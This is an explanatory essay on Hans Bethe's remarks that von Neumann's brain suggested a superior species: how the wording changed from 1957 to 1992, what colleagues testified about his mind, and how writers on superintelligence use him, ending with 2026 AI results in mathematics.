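# Hans Bethe's remark that von Neumann's brain suggests a species superior to man

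## What Bethe said and where it was printed

In February 1957, the month the mathematician John von Neumann died, *Life* magazine published *Passing of a Great Mind*, a long tribute by the journalist Clay Blair Jr. (1957). Near the start, it quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who had "sometimes wondered whether a brain like Von Neumann's" did not "indicate a species superior to that of man". The remark has since become a stock compliment, and writers often use von Neumann as an example when discussing artificial intelligence (AI) that might far surpass people.

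Von Neumann (1903–1957) grew up in Budapest, the eldest son of a wealthy Jewish banker, and made his name in Germany in his twenties with work on the mathematics of quantum theory. He moved to Princeton around 1930 and soon became one of the first professors at the Institute for Advanced Study, along with Albert Einstein. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern he founded game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He designed one of the early electronic computers, and by the mid-1950s he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and advised the Air Force on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles.

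Bethe (1906–2005) came from Strasbourg. He lost his university post in Germany in 1933 because of his Jewish background, and from 1935 he taught at Cornell University. In 1939 he published a description of the cycle of nuclear reactions that powers the heavier stars.

Bethe had worked with von Neumann and disagreed with him politically, so his praise was not a favor to an ally. They worked together at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States built the first atomic bombs. Bethe ran the theoretical physics division, and von Neumann visited between other war work in Washington and England. Both worked on implosion, a way of setting off a bomb by surrounding its core with explosives that squeeze it inward from every side. Bethe helped develop the theory, and von Neumann the mathematics of the shaped charges that keep the compression even. After the war both worked on the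 hydrogen bomb. Bethe joined in the hope of proving that nobody could make one, and he later campaigned against nuclear testing and the arms race. Von Neumann wanted to start calculating at once and, according to Blair, was arguing in 1950 for a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

Writers on AI use the word *superintelligence* for a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field of thought. The best human performance is hard to picture without a particular person in mind, and von Neumann is the usual choice. He worked in an unusual number of fields, and the people who vouched for his ability were themselves among the ablest scientists of the century. Someone writing about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI might do great and lasting harm, can therefore ask what a machine far more able than von Neumann would be like, or what a million machines as able as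 him could do. People often confuse these two questions.

Wikipedia's *John von Neumann*, in a copy from December 2021, traces the first use of the word "singularity" in a technological sense to von Neumann. His friend the mathematician Stanisław Ulam reported that he talked about ever faster progress and a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Blair writes in the *Life* tribute that von Neumann spent his last working months on a paper about brains and computers, and saw no reason in principle why a machine might not someday do most of what a human brain does and also build more machines like itself.

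### The tribute in *Life*

Blair's article appeared in the issue of 25 February 1957, on pages 89 to 104, seventeen days after von Neumann's death. Bethe's sentence is on page 90. No earlier printing has been found. The article's text circulates online in a 2018 transcription that contains typing errors, such as "Clary" for the author's first name and "threes" for "trees" in von Neumann's joke about a car crash. Bethe's sentence seems to have been copied correctly, since Wikipedia has the same wording.

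The remark comes after a scene at Walter Reed Hospital in Washington, where cabinet members and generals kept consulting von Neumann as he was dying. Blair then claims that von Neumann's work brought the atomic bomb forward by at least a year and the hydrogen bomb by months. Edward Teller, the physicist whom Blair calls the hydrogen bomb's chief designer, jokes that von Neumann was one of the few mathematicians who could "descend to the level of the physicist". Blair next reports, without giving names, that many theoretical physicists had learned more about methods of scientific thinking from von Neumann than from any other colleague. Bethe's remark ends the paragraph.

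Bethe's remark comes straight after a joke by Teller and may be partly a joke itself. Blair describes Teller's line as "wry humor" but doesn't describe Bethe's that way, so a reader in 1957 would probably have thought Bethe was more or less serious. This is weak evidence that he was, because Bethe could joke with a straight face. When he was a young researcher in Cambridge, he and two friends wrote a spoof paper that derived a fundamental constant of physics from the temperature of absolute zero in degrees Celsius, and they had to apologize for it.

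Blair gives no occasion or date for the remark, but his verbs are a faint clue to when Bethe made it. He writes that Teller "once said" his line but that Bethe "says" his. He also uses "says" for von Neumann's widow, whose comments read like answers to an interviewer, so Bethe may well have spoken to *Life* for the article. If he did, he was using "sometimes wondered" to describe, in the weeks after von Neumann's death, a thought he had already had more than once.

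Blair's facts need checking. He gives von Neumann's age at death as 54, when it was 53, and says von Neumann wrote his book on quantum mechanics at 23, though it came out in 1932, when he was 28. Many of the best stories in the piece come from "a friend" or an unnamed member of the Institute. Bethe's remark is better sourced, because Blair names him, and Bethe was alive, well known and free to object. Thirty-five years later Bethe put his name to a stronger version, which strongly supports the original quotation.

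Blair's article was a tribute to a man who had died two weeks earlier, so it was unlikely to be a detached assessment. Praise for von Neumann was plentiful that year. Ulam, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial for fellow mathematicians, remarked that "many eminent voices" had preceded his own. He opens by calling von Neumann a "universal intellect" and his mind "most original, penetrating, and versatile", but doesn't suggest that he was more than human. Blair did include unflattering details: von Neumann was not an outstanding teacher for many of his students, he wrecked cars, and he once sulked for weeks when a friend appeared to beat him to an answer. But Blair quotes no one who questions the quality of von Neumann's mind.

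### The jacket of Macrae's biography

The second version of the remark is an endorsement on the jacket of *John von Neumann*, a biography for general readers by Norman Macrae, a former editor at *The Economist*. Pantheon published the book in 1992, and the American Mathematical Society reprinted it in 1999, as Gouvêa (1999) noted in *John von Neumann*, a review of the new edition. Bethe wrote that he had "always thought" von Neumann's brain "indicated that he belonged to a new species, an evolution beyond man". He also commended Macrae for showing "how this brain was nurtured" and how it then affected the world.

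Two online copies of this text differ slightly. Clark (1997), in *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?*, a mailing-list post of 30 January 1997, has "Johnny's brain" and "Evolution" with a capital E. A Hungarian bookseller's transcription of Macrae's jacket has "[von Neumann's]" and a lowercase "evolution". Square brackets mark an editor's substitution, so it looks like Bethe wrote "Johnny's", the name von Neumann went by in America. Clark posted his copy two years before the reprint, so he must have used an earlier printing, most likely the original.

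The endorsement is firmer than the sentence in *Life* at almost every point. "Sometimes" became "always" and "wondered whether" became "thought", so Bethe now remembered an occasional question as an opinion he had held all along. In 1957 he asked what a type of brain, "a brain like" von Neumann's, might be a sign of, but in 1992 he placed von Neumann himself in a new species. The earlier word "superior" only ranks that species above ours, while "an evolution beyond man" also suggests a line of descent with von Neumann further along it.

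The two versions can't both be exact, because someone who had always thought it would hardly have said in 1957 that he sometimes wondered. Bethe was about 86 when the biography came out, and he was looking back half a century to wartime Los Alamos. He may have grown surer with age, or he may have been shortening an old line to fit the two sentences that a book jacket allows. He didn't explain either version. The more hesitant sentence, in *Life*, is better evidence of what he thought of von Neumann at the time because it is 35 years closer to the events.

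Bethe's second sentence on the jacket suggests a less literal reading of the first. He writes there that somebody "nurtured" the brain, which implies a childhood, parents and tutors, and he liked the book for describing them. Upbringing can matter in any species, so the two sentences don't contradict each other, but the remark reads more like the largest compliment he could find than a proposal of a break in human evolution.

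Jacket endorsements are advertising, and publishers choose them for warmth. The book itself was admiring, and Kirkus Reviews, a book-review magazine, complained in 1992 of Macrae's "unabashed reverence for his subject". An endorsement could still include reservations. Daniel Kevles, a historian of science at the California Institute of Technology, said in the middle of his praise on Macrae's jacket that he was among the critics of von Neumann's politics. The third endorser, Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, expressed no reservations. Bethe could have raised some, given his record on the arms race, but he commented only on von Neumann's brain.

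The endorsement and the magazine quotation are one man's thought, printed twice on occasions that called for praise, so they are not independent evidence. Together they make it very likely that the thought was really Bethe's and that he was content to have it printed under his name. Neither shows how seriously he meant the word "species".

### How later pages changed the wording

The versions that most people are likely to find online leave out some of the detail. In December 2021, Wikipedia's article quoted the two remarks together and made clear that the second came later. But it shortened the second to "[von Neumann's] brain indicated a new species, an evolution beyond man", omitting "I always thought" and "that he belonged to" without ellipses. The first omission matters more, because it makes Bethe's opinion read as a finding about von Neumann's brain.

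The short form of the remark then spread. In the Physics Forums thread *What did Hans Bethe think of von Neumann's quantum logic?*, Suekdccia introduced both remarks with "he once said" and gave no dates or sources, so readers couldn't tell that they were made 35 years apart. Suekdccia took them as proof that Bethe greatly admired von Neumann's work, and asked whether he also admired quantum logic, von Neumann's attempt to fit the rules of logic to quantum physics. Someone replied that nobody could say for certain unless Bethe had put it in writing.

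A summary at the top of the same thread goes much further. According to the summary, Bethe suggests that von Neumann's intellect was "an evolutionary leap beyond humanity", Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner echo him, and von Neumann's peers agree that his mind had no equal. Teller and Wigner marvel at how von Neumann thought in a long Wikipedia extract lower down the page, but neither mentions a species there. The summary presents one physicist's occasional wondering as something close to a professional consensus.

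Others, including the physicist Stephen Hsu, have reused the bolder 1992 wording elsewhere.

Later sources also describe Bethe differently. Wikipedia introduces the 1957 sentence with "Nobel Laureate Hans Bethe said", and Suekdccia does much the same. Bethe won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1967, ten years after the issue of *Life*. Blair identified him by his wartime job as director of the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos. That description was more useful because it told readers how Bethe knew von Neumann.

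## What von Neumann's colleagues saw, and whether "species" fits

Bethe was one of many scientists who worked with von Neumann and later tried to describe his mind. Some reported what they had seen, and others passed on stories that had changed in the telling. The mathematician Paul Halmos, who had been von Neumann's assistant, did both in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). He warned that many of the stories were "undocumented and unverifiable", but he told them anyway because he thought that even an invented story about a folk hero gives a strong hint of what the hero was like. An invented story may reflect von Neumann's reputation, but it can't show how fast he really thought.

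Several of the best-known stories look doubtful. Blair and Halmos give different accounts of the man who seemed to beat von Neumann to an answer. In Blair's, he is a friend at a party who had already spent a week on the problem. In Halmos's, he is a young scientist at an Army testing ground who had already worked out three cases of a formula, the last with half a day's work on a desk calculator. Halmos also says that von Neumann divided eight-digit numbers in his head at 6 and mastered calculus at 8, but Blair had said this in nearly the same words 16 years earlier, so Halmos's version is probably not separate confirmation. Blair also writes that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a military research organization, asked for a new computer to handle a problem, which von Neumann then solved on the spot. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog essay on a later biography, points out that *Life*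 gave no source for this.

Von Neumann denied a story in which the mathematician Hermann Weyl gives a long and difficult proof in a lecture, and the young von Neumann walks to the board and proves the same theorem in about 15 lines. Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann on computers, told the mathematician Albert Tucker in an interview that he had asked von Neumann about the story and learned that it never happened (Goldstine and Tucker, 1985, in *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s*).

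### Speed, memory and breadth

The evidence for von Neumann's speed is strong because it comes from people who were very able themselves. Eugene Wigner was a year ahead of him at school in Budapest and later won a Nobel Prize in physics. In recollections published in 1992, Wigner listed the great physicists he had known, including Max Planck, Werner Heisenberg and Einstein, and said that none of them had a mind "as quick and acute" as von Neumann's. He had often said so in front of them, and nobody had disagreed. They may have been polite, but few people were in a better position to compare.

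Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, reportedly told his colleague Herbert Anderson that he could calculate in his head ten times as fast as Anderson, and that von Neumann was ten times as fast as Fermi. The usual source is a book of reminiscences from 2004, fifty years after Fermi's death, so the wording may not be exact. Anderson (1986), in *Metropolis, Monte Carlo, and the MANIAC*, does recall racing Fermi around 1939. Fermi, using a hand-cranked calculating machine, beat Anderson's slide rule every time, until Anderson got a better machine and Fermi had to buy one too. Fermi clearly cared about speed and noticed who was faster, but "ten times" was a figure of speech.

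Halmos comes closer to measuring von Neumann's speed. In a lecture on rings of operators, a branch of algebra that von Neumann had largely created, von Neumann remarked that two distinctions gave four possible cases, then paused to work out whether all four occur. Halmos and other mathematicians in the audience, who had been learning the subject from him for some time, needed about ten seconds to check. Von Neumann took about two, though he knew the subject better than anyone.

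The most famous story about von Neumann's speed is less impressive than it sounds. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The easy way to find the fly's total distance is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. Von Neumann answered at once, and when the questioner said he must have known the trick, he replied that he had simply summed the infinite series. Wigner also told the story and named the physicist Max Born as the questioner, so it probably has some basis. But the series is simple. The fly's first leg is 12 miles and each later leg is a fifth of the one before, so the total is 12 ÷ (1 − 1/5) = 15. A good mathematician could do that in his head, though probably not instantly.

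Goldstine is the main witness for von Neumann's memory. In his 1972 history of computing, he described testing it by asking how Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* began. Von Neumann started reciting the first chapter and went on for ten or fifteen minutes, until Goldstine stopped him. Goldstine doesn't mention checking the words against a copy, but he did check on another occasion, when von Neumann was lecturing in English on work he had published in German about 20 years before. Goldstine followed along in the German text and found that von Neumann was translating it word for word, although it helped that von Neumann had written it himself.

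Von Neumann's memory had odd gaps. Blair reports that he could rarely remember a name and hid this by bowing elaborately when introducing guests. According to his wife, he once went to get her a glass of water and came back to ask where they kept the glasses, though they had lived in the house for 17 years. Goldstine saw an extraordinary memory for written text, but that doesn't mean von Neumann remembered everything.

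Von Neumann's publications and his colleagues' testimony are both evidence of his breadth. Halmos counted more than 150 papers, of which about 60 were in pure mathematics, 20 in physics and 60 in applied mathematics, including statistics, game theory and computing. Wigner thought that von Neumann had contributed to every part of mathematics except number theory and topology, and that nobody else had done as much.

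Goldstine's book also contains a joke people used to tell in Princeton, that von Neumann was really a demigod who had studied humans carefully and could imitate them perfectly. Goldstine told it to show how warm and sociable von Neumann was. Colleagues were joking about an idea very close to Bethe's, which makes it somewhat more likely that Bethe was half joking too.

### What he found hard

The same witnesses are frank about von Neumann's weaknesses. Wigner praised his quickness but said that Einstein's understanding was deeper and his mind "both more penetrating and more original". He thought von Neumann never produced anything as original as the theory of relativity. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Salomon Bochner (1958) wrote that von Neumann had equals in the traditional parts of mathematics and that, unlike several physicists of the 1920s, he didn't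 discover a basic truth of physics. Bochner thought other experts could have done everything in even von Neumann's admired theory of operators, and one of those experts, Frederic Riesz, wondered in print what he himself had been doing all those years.

Von Neumann was particularly weak in topology, the study of the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. He told Goldstine that he had "no facility at all" in it, and Tucker once watched him produce a quick proof of a topological result and found it clumsy. Halmos remembered that von Neumann had to ask about a rectangle on a blackboard with arrows along its sides, a standard diagram that most graduate students knew. It represents a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the arrows show which edges to glue together.

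In the early 1940s Ulam gave von Neumann a mock doctoral examination, looking for gaps. Von Neumann couldn't satisfactorily answer questions in differential geometry, number theory and algebra. They decided that doctoral examinations might not mean very much. His knowledge had limits, but most mathematicians would have gaps if a friend looked for them, so the results don't show that he knew a narrower range of mathematics than his colleagues. The comparison with Weyl is more informative. Goldstine thought Weyl was probably the deeper mathematician, and Tucker added that Weyl was also the broader. For speed, though, Goldstine thought von Neumann the most brilliant mathematician he had known. He said that someone who combined the two men's gifts would be Isaac Newton.

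Von Neumann also tended to put a problem aside when he couldn't make progress. Weyl's son remembered hearing groans from his father's study, but when von Neumann and Goldstine got stuck, von Neumann would stop for the day. Sometimes he telephoned at two in the morning with the proof, but other times he took a month to find it, or Goldstine found it first. An unnamed colleague told Blair that von Neumann solved a problem "right away or not at all", and Ulam thought he would rather switch to a new problem than look for weak spots in a hard one.

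That habit had exceptions. Halmos admired how von Neumann pushed through enormous calculations that would have sent other people looking for another approach. Von Neumann also spent days trying to prove the opposite of what Kurt Gödel later established about the limits of mathematical proof. He told Goldstine that he had dreamed most of the proof on two successive nights, and that it was lucky for mathematics that he didn't dream on the third. Ulam suspected that missing Gödel's discovery was one reason von Neumann doubted his own creativity.

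The witnesses establish that von Neumann was exceptionally fast, could recall long texts, and did important work in an unusual number of fields, but not that he was the deepest or most original thinker of his time. Those who compared him with Einstein or Weyl on depth ranked him second. Bethe suggested that von Neumann's brain was superior overall, without distinguishing depth from his other abilities.

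### The word "species"

Biologists most often define a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another in nature but not with members of other such groups. Intellectual ability is not a criterion. Von Neumann had human parents, and his daughter Marina had children of her own, so by this definition he was human. One person also can't be a species, because a species is a population. Bethe can hardly have meant the word in this sense.

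Bethe may have been thinking of an idea from fiction. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John* (1935) popularized the name *Homo superior* for a species that might come after ours. Its hero, John, is a child prodigy, born by mutation to ordinary parents, who regards normal people much as they regard animals. Bethe's "species superior to that of man" is almost a translation of Stapledon's term, although nothing shows that he had read the book. Even Stapledon's hero belongs to a population. He searches the world for others of his kind and founds a colony with them.

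People also use "species" loosely to mean a type, as Bochner did in 1958 when he wrote that von Neumann was a mathematician by intellect but "by species he was a scientific man". Halmos came closer to Bethe's question when he divided heroes into those who are like the rest of us, only much more so, and those who seem to have an "extra-human spark". He put von Neumann in the first group, because everyone can think clearly some of the time and von Neumann did it far better and all the time.

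Some arithmetic shows that Halmos's view is at least possible. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit for how far a person is from the average of a population. Many human traits roughly follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which about 68% of people fall within 1 SD of the average and about 95% within 2 SD. Suppose that intellectual ability follows this curve and that von Neumann was 6 SD above the average, which is Stephen Hsu's guess. About one person in a billion would be at or above that level. About 2.8 billion people were alive in 1957, so on these assumptions we would expect two or three people as able as von Neumann without any need for a new species.

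The result depends heavily on the guess. At 5 SD there would have been about 800 such people in 1957, and at 7 SD the chance of even one would have been about 1 in 280. No test score of von Neumann's is known, so nobody can say which figure is closest. The reasoning is also partly circular, because placing him 6 SD along the human curve assumes that he belongs on it. The calculation shows only that his ability could have been an extreme case of ordinary human variation.

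Nobody has checked whether the normal curve holds this far from the average, which would require testing billions of people. For height, the curve underestimates the number of extreme cases. American men average about 176 cm, with an SD of about 7 cm, so on a normal curve only about one man in a billion would be 218 cm (7 feet 2 inches) or taller, but dozens of men that tall have played professional basketball. If the same is true of ability, people like von Neumann would be more common than the calculation suggests, and there would be even less reason to place him in a separate species.

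The one or two others could have existed without anyone being able to name them. Von Neumann had governesses who taught him languages, his father's large library and a university mathematician as a private tutor. Most of the 2.8 billion people alive in 1957 had nothing like this, and someone born with the same gifts in a poor village might never have learned algebra.

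## From von Neumann to minds far above the human range

Many writers on AI use von Neumann as an example, but few seem to quote Bethe directly. Stephen Hsu, the physicist who guessed that von Neumann was 6 SD above the average, does so in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a *Nautilus* article. He writes that Bethe's remark established "the range of possibilities for human cognition", which is odd because the remark suggests that von Neumann might not have been human. Hsu also writes that Bethe thought von Neumann "was from another species", but the wording on the book jacket is "belonged to a new species". *The Smartest Man Who Ever Lived*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, opens with AI and then quotes the milder sentence from 1957, but it is about von Neumann's part in inventing the bomb and the computer.

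Hsu also quotes Bethe's remark in a technical paper, *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), where it appears before the introduction. A later section heading, "An evolution beyond man?", echoes the remark.

Other writers discuss von Neumann without mentioning Bethe. In the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris asks the audience to picture a spectrum of intelligence with von Neumann on it, then "you and me", then a chicken. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the spectrum extends much further up than we imagine. Harris says only that von Neumann was among the smartest people ever if half the stories about him are half true. But ranking von Neumann above most people and chickens gives no evidence of how far the spectrum extends beyond him.

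A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why do people think humans are stupid* makes a more modest claim. The commenter writes that we know a mind like von Neumann's is possible and that we have no idea where the limits are, apart from those set by thermodynamics.

### The argument step by step

Writers seldom set out the whole argument from von Neumann to superintelligence. In full it goes like this:

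1. Von Neumann far surpassed other very able people.
2. His brain differed only slightly from theirs.
3. So small physical differences between brains can make large differences in ability.
4. Machines don't share the brain's limits of size, energy and signal speed.
5. So machines could go much further beyond von Neumann than he went beyond other people.

There is good evidence that von Neumann thought much faster than his colleagues, but poor evidence that he thought much more deeply, since Wigner ranked Einstein above him in depth and Goldstine ranked Weyl above him. Even for speed, the closest thing to a measurement is Halmos's story of two seconds against ten.

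We can safely assume that von Neumann's brain was much like other human brains, with the same parts and the same food to run on. Hsu gives a rough idea of how small the inherited differences between people are. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and two people differ at about one letter in a thousand, whereas a human and a chimpanzee differ at about one in a hundred. Some of von Neumann's lead must also have come from his tutors and his father's library, which leaves less for small differences in the brain to explain.

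Luke Muehlhauser lists several limits of the human brain in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011). Nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second at most, about four million times slower than a machine could. The brain's size is limited because the skull has to fit through the birth canal and the body has to feed the brain, while engineers can put a larger machine in a bigger building. The brain also can't rapidly do any computation that takes more than about a hundred steps in a row, so it has to do a great deal in parallel. And we can hardly inspect or edit our own methods of thinking, whereas a programmer can inspect and edit software.

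The weak point is the last step. Removing a limit helps only if that limit was holding ability back and someone knows how to use the extra room. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, but elephants don't do mathematics. Hsu argues similarly in *Nautilus* that evolution needed billions of years and trillions of creatures to find minds like ours, and that people had little idea how to find the few computer programs that would be intelligent. So his article, one of the few on AI to quote Bethe, is partly a warning against expecting machine intelligence to come easily. He expected genetic engineering to produce people well beyond von Neumann in ability, and he expected those people to help build the machines.

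### Is the human range wide or narrow?

The argument starts from a large gap between von Neumann and everyone else. Two well-known essays about superintelligence start from the seemingly opposite claim that the whole range of human ability is narrow.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that human intelligence covers only a small part of the possible range. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left, and the two humans almost touching. People usually imagine a shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky points out that both humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that Einstein has at most a few "engine tweaks". When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should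 be far off to the right.

Muehlhauser writes that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is small next to the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. Few people would dispute that, but a chimpanzee is much closer to us than a mouse is. By Hsu's count of DNA letters, two people differ about a tenth as much as a person and a chimpanzee do. That fraction is small, though perhaps not as small as Yudkowsky's diagram makes it look. The count is crude, since most of those letters have nothing to do with the brain.

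Neither essay mentions von Neumann, but he could replace Einstein in both without changing the reasoning, which only requires someone near the top of the human range to show how much space remains above it. A writer could also use him for the opposite claim, that minds can differ greatly within that range, because so many brilliant people testified that he outclassed them.

The two claims are compatible if they are about different things. Yudkowsky is comparing how brains are built, and Hofstadter was probably thinking of what people can do with them. A small difference in construction can go with a large difference in results, which is the third step of the argument above. On this reading, the narrow range even supports the argument, because if a few tweaks separate Einstein from the village idiot, a thorough redesign might achieve much more.

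The two claims conflict if both are about ability itself, because ability can't vary both enormously and hardly at all among people. Which claim a writer chooses affects how long AI would take to pass through the human range. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* uses an imaginary scale on which a chimpanzee scores 30, a village idiot 60 and Einstein 200. If computers gained two points a year, they would need 15 years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot and another 70 to reach Einstein. On Yudkowsky's line, steady progress would take them past both humans at almost the same time. Alexander chose his numbers only as an illustration and warns that IQ doesn't really work like this.

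Yudkowsky admits that his picture of the far right of the line, with planet-sized brains and galactic overminds, comes from science fiction, and that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. His essay gives a good reason to doubt that Einstein marks a natural limit, but no evidence about how far intelligence can exceed his.

### Hsu's calculation

Hsu tries to estimate from human genetics how far intelligence could exceed that of the ablest people so far. His calculation bears on AI only indirectly, by testing whether those people are close to the limit of even a human brain.

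Hsu assumes that about 10,000 genetic variants each affect intelligence by a small amount, and that their effects add up. Each person inherits a different number of helpful variants by chance. When many small chances add up, the typical spread is roughly the square root of their number, which here is 100, so about 100 extra helpful variants raise a person by 1 SD. Von Neumann, at 6 SD, would have had about 600 more than the average person. Someone with all 10,000 would be roughly 100 SD above average, which Hsu translates in *Nautilus* into an IQ of over 1,000. He explains that nobody like that has ever been born because such a combination is far too unlikely given the number of people who have lived.

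Hsu simplifies the calculation by ignoring how common the variants are. Earlier in the paper, he gives an example in which each harmful variant has a frequency of 10%. The average person then has 1,000 harmful variants and already has the helpful form of the other 9,000. One SD is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30 variants, so von Neumann would have had about 180 fewer harmful variants than average. Removing all 1,000 would gain about 33 SD instead of 100. That is more than five times von Neumann's supposed lead, so Hsu's conclusion still holds.

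The figure of 10,000 is uncertain too. Hsu got it by comparing the DNA of several thousand people and estimating how many more differences there were between pairs whose ability was further apart. He found about 40 more for each standard deviation, but he says the random noise was somewhat larger than that. He takes the result mainly as a sign that the true number isn't much above 10,000.

Hsu's best evidence that such large changes can happen comes from farming. In an experiment that began near the end of the 19th century, breeders selected one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low oil content for more than 100 generations. The two strains ended up about 32 of the original population's standard deviations apart, though neither moved that far from the starting point, and selection was still working. He also mentions chickens, which laid about one egg a month in the wild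 and now lay almost one a day.

These examples show that breeding can take a trait far beyond anything in the original population, but not that intelligence would behave like oil in a maize kernel. In Hsu's example, people from 3 SD below average to 3 SD above carry between about 1,100 and 900 harmful variants. A straight line may fit very well within that narrow range, and he gives good reasons to think it does. The calculation extends that line to zero harmful variants. Genes that hardly interfere with each other in ordinary people might interfere more long before that point, or the gains might get smaller.

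Hsu's calculation can be checked against height, for which he estimated about the same number of variants. At about 7 cm per SD, a man 100 SD above the average would be almost nine meters tall, and one 33 SD above it about four meters. Neither could walk on human bones, because weight increases faster with size than bone strength does. Brains need energy, blood and cooling, so they probably have similar limits. Hsu's calculation makes it likely that people much more able than von Neumann are possible, but 100 SD is not a forecast of how able they could be.

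### Scales, dimensions and ceilings

All these lines and SDs face the objection that nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence. IQ is close to an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without showing how far apart they are, like finishing places in a race. Testers rank people against each other and convert the ranks into points on a normal curve, so a score of 1,000 would describe someone's rank in a population that doesn't exist. Hsu believes that human genes could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann "as he was beyond a normal human", but without a unit we can't tell whether two such gaps are equal. Harris and Yudkowsky also had no unit for setting the distances on their lines.

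A ranking is still enough to show that something can be above von Neumann, but to give "far above" a meaning, we can measure results instead of intelligence. Chess does this with Elo ratings, which convert the gap between two players into an expected score. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent gets. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached, and the best programs are rated roughly 3,600. The comparison is rough because the programs mostly play each other, but a gap of 700 points would leave Carlsen with less than 2% of the points. We can also measure time taken or the share of problems solved. Each of these measures applies only to a particular task, and there is no agreed way to combine results across tasks.

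Intelligence has many dimensions, so adding them up may not make sense. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that people, animals and machines each have their own mix of abilities. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody ranks squirrels above people. Steven Pinker made a similar case in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted on his blog. He argued that there are as many kinds of intelligence as goals and environments, so an all-purpose superintelligence is a confused idea. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, added in 2017 that most of what a person can do comes from education, tools and the rest of civilization, and that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things.

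Von Neumann supports their view, since he was quick but weak in topology and unable to find the glasses in his own kitchen. But even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be ahead on most of them, or on those that matter most. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) asks whether AI systems could outperform the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. We can answer that for each task without placing minds on a single scale, even if "intelligence" has no single meaning. Chollet's point about civilization is correct, but AI models learn from an enormous amount of what civilization has written down, so they get much of the same help.

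Some tasks have a ceiling. Any careful adult can play perfect noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better. The best chess programs are so close to perfect that their games from the normal starting position nearly always end in draws, so organizers make them start from lopsided positions. Hsu's chickens are also near a ceiling, because a hen needs about a day to make an egg. Raye argues for more general ceilings in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. Some processes, such as turbulence, can be predicted only by working through every step, and the speed of light delays signals inside a very large computer.

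Chess shows that a task can have a limit that is still far above the best human performance. No one could have known how far above by studying grandmasters. The limits will differ from task to task. Predicting turbulence may be beyond any mind, while medicine and engineering may leave much to improve on. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes a 2010 review in which the futurist Anders Sandberg wrote that the field still needed a way to bound what superhuman minds could do. Not knowing where a limit lies is no evidence that it is far away.

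### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Until recently, the claim that machines could surpass the best human thinkers rested mostly on analogies and games. In 2026, direct evidence came from mathematics, von Neumann's own field.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs in a finite set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with many more such pairs than he conjectured. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

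By July someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials never squashes or folds space at any point, in a precise algebraic sense, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

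In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the model had also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved before. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

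These results show that AI can now settle mathematical problems that defeated the best mathematicians for generations. One such result would be weaker evidence of a mind above the human range, because people also settle very old problems. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem after it had been open for more than 350 years. Settling two famous problems from different branches of mathematics in about three months is stronger evidence. The jump from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months also fits the idea of a narrow human range, at least for this kind of problem.

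It is much harder to say how far these systems exceed the best people. FrontierMath can't show it, because a model that gets nearly everything right would score about the same as one a thousand times better. A solved conjecture shows only that the solver was good enough for that conjecture. A person might have needed another year to find the same counterexample, or another century. A finished proof also doesn't show whether it came from better thinking or from trying more ideas, faster, than any person could.

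The quality of some proofs does matter. *Mo Putera's Shortform* reports that the mathematician Jared Lichtman, an expert on the problem GPT-5.4 Pro solved, described its solution as being from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. He was praising its elegance, which sheer volume of work rarely produces. The same page also notes that mathematicians invent definitions and concepts as well as prove theorems. Von Neumann did both when he founded game theory and the theory of operators. People posed the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the FrontierMath questions, so AI's results on them don't show whether it could open a new field as he did.

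## The argument from a million von Neumanns

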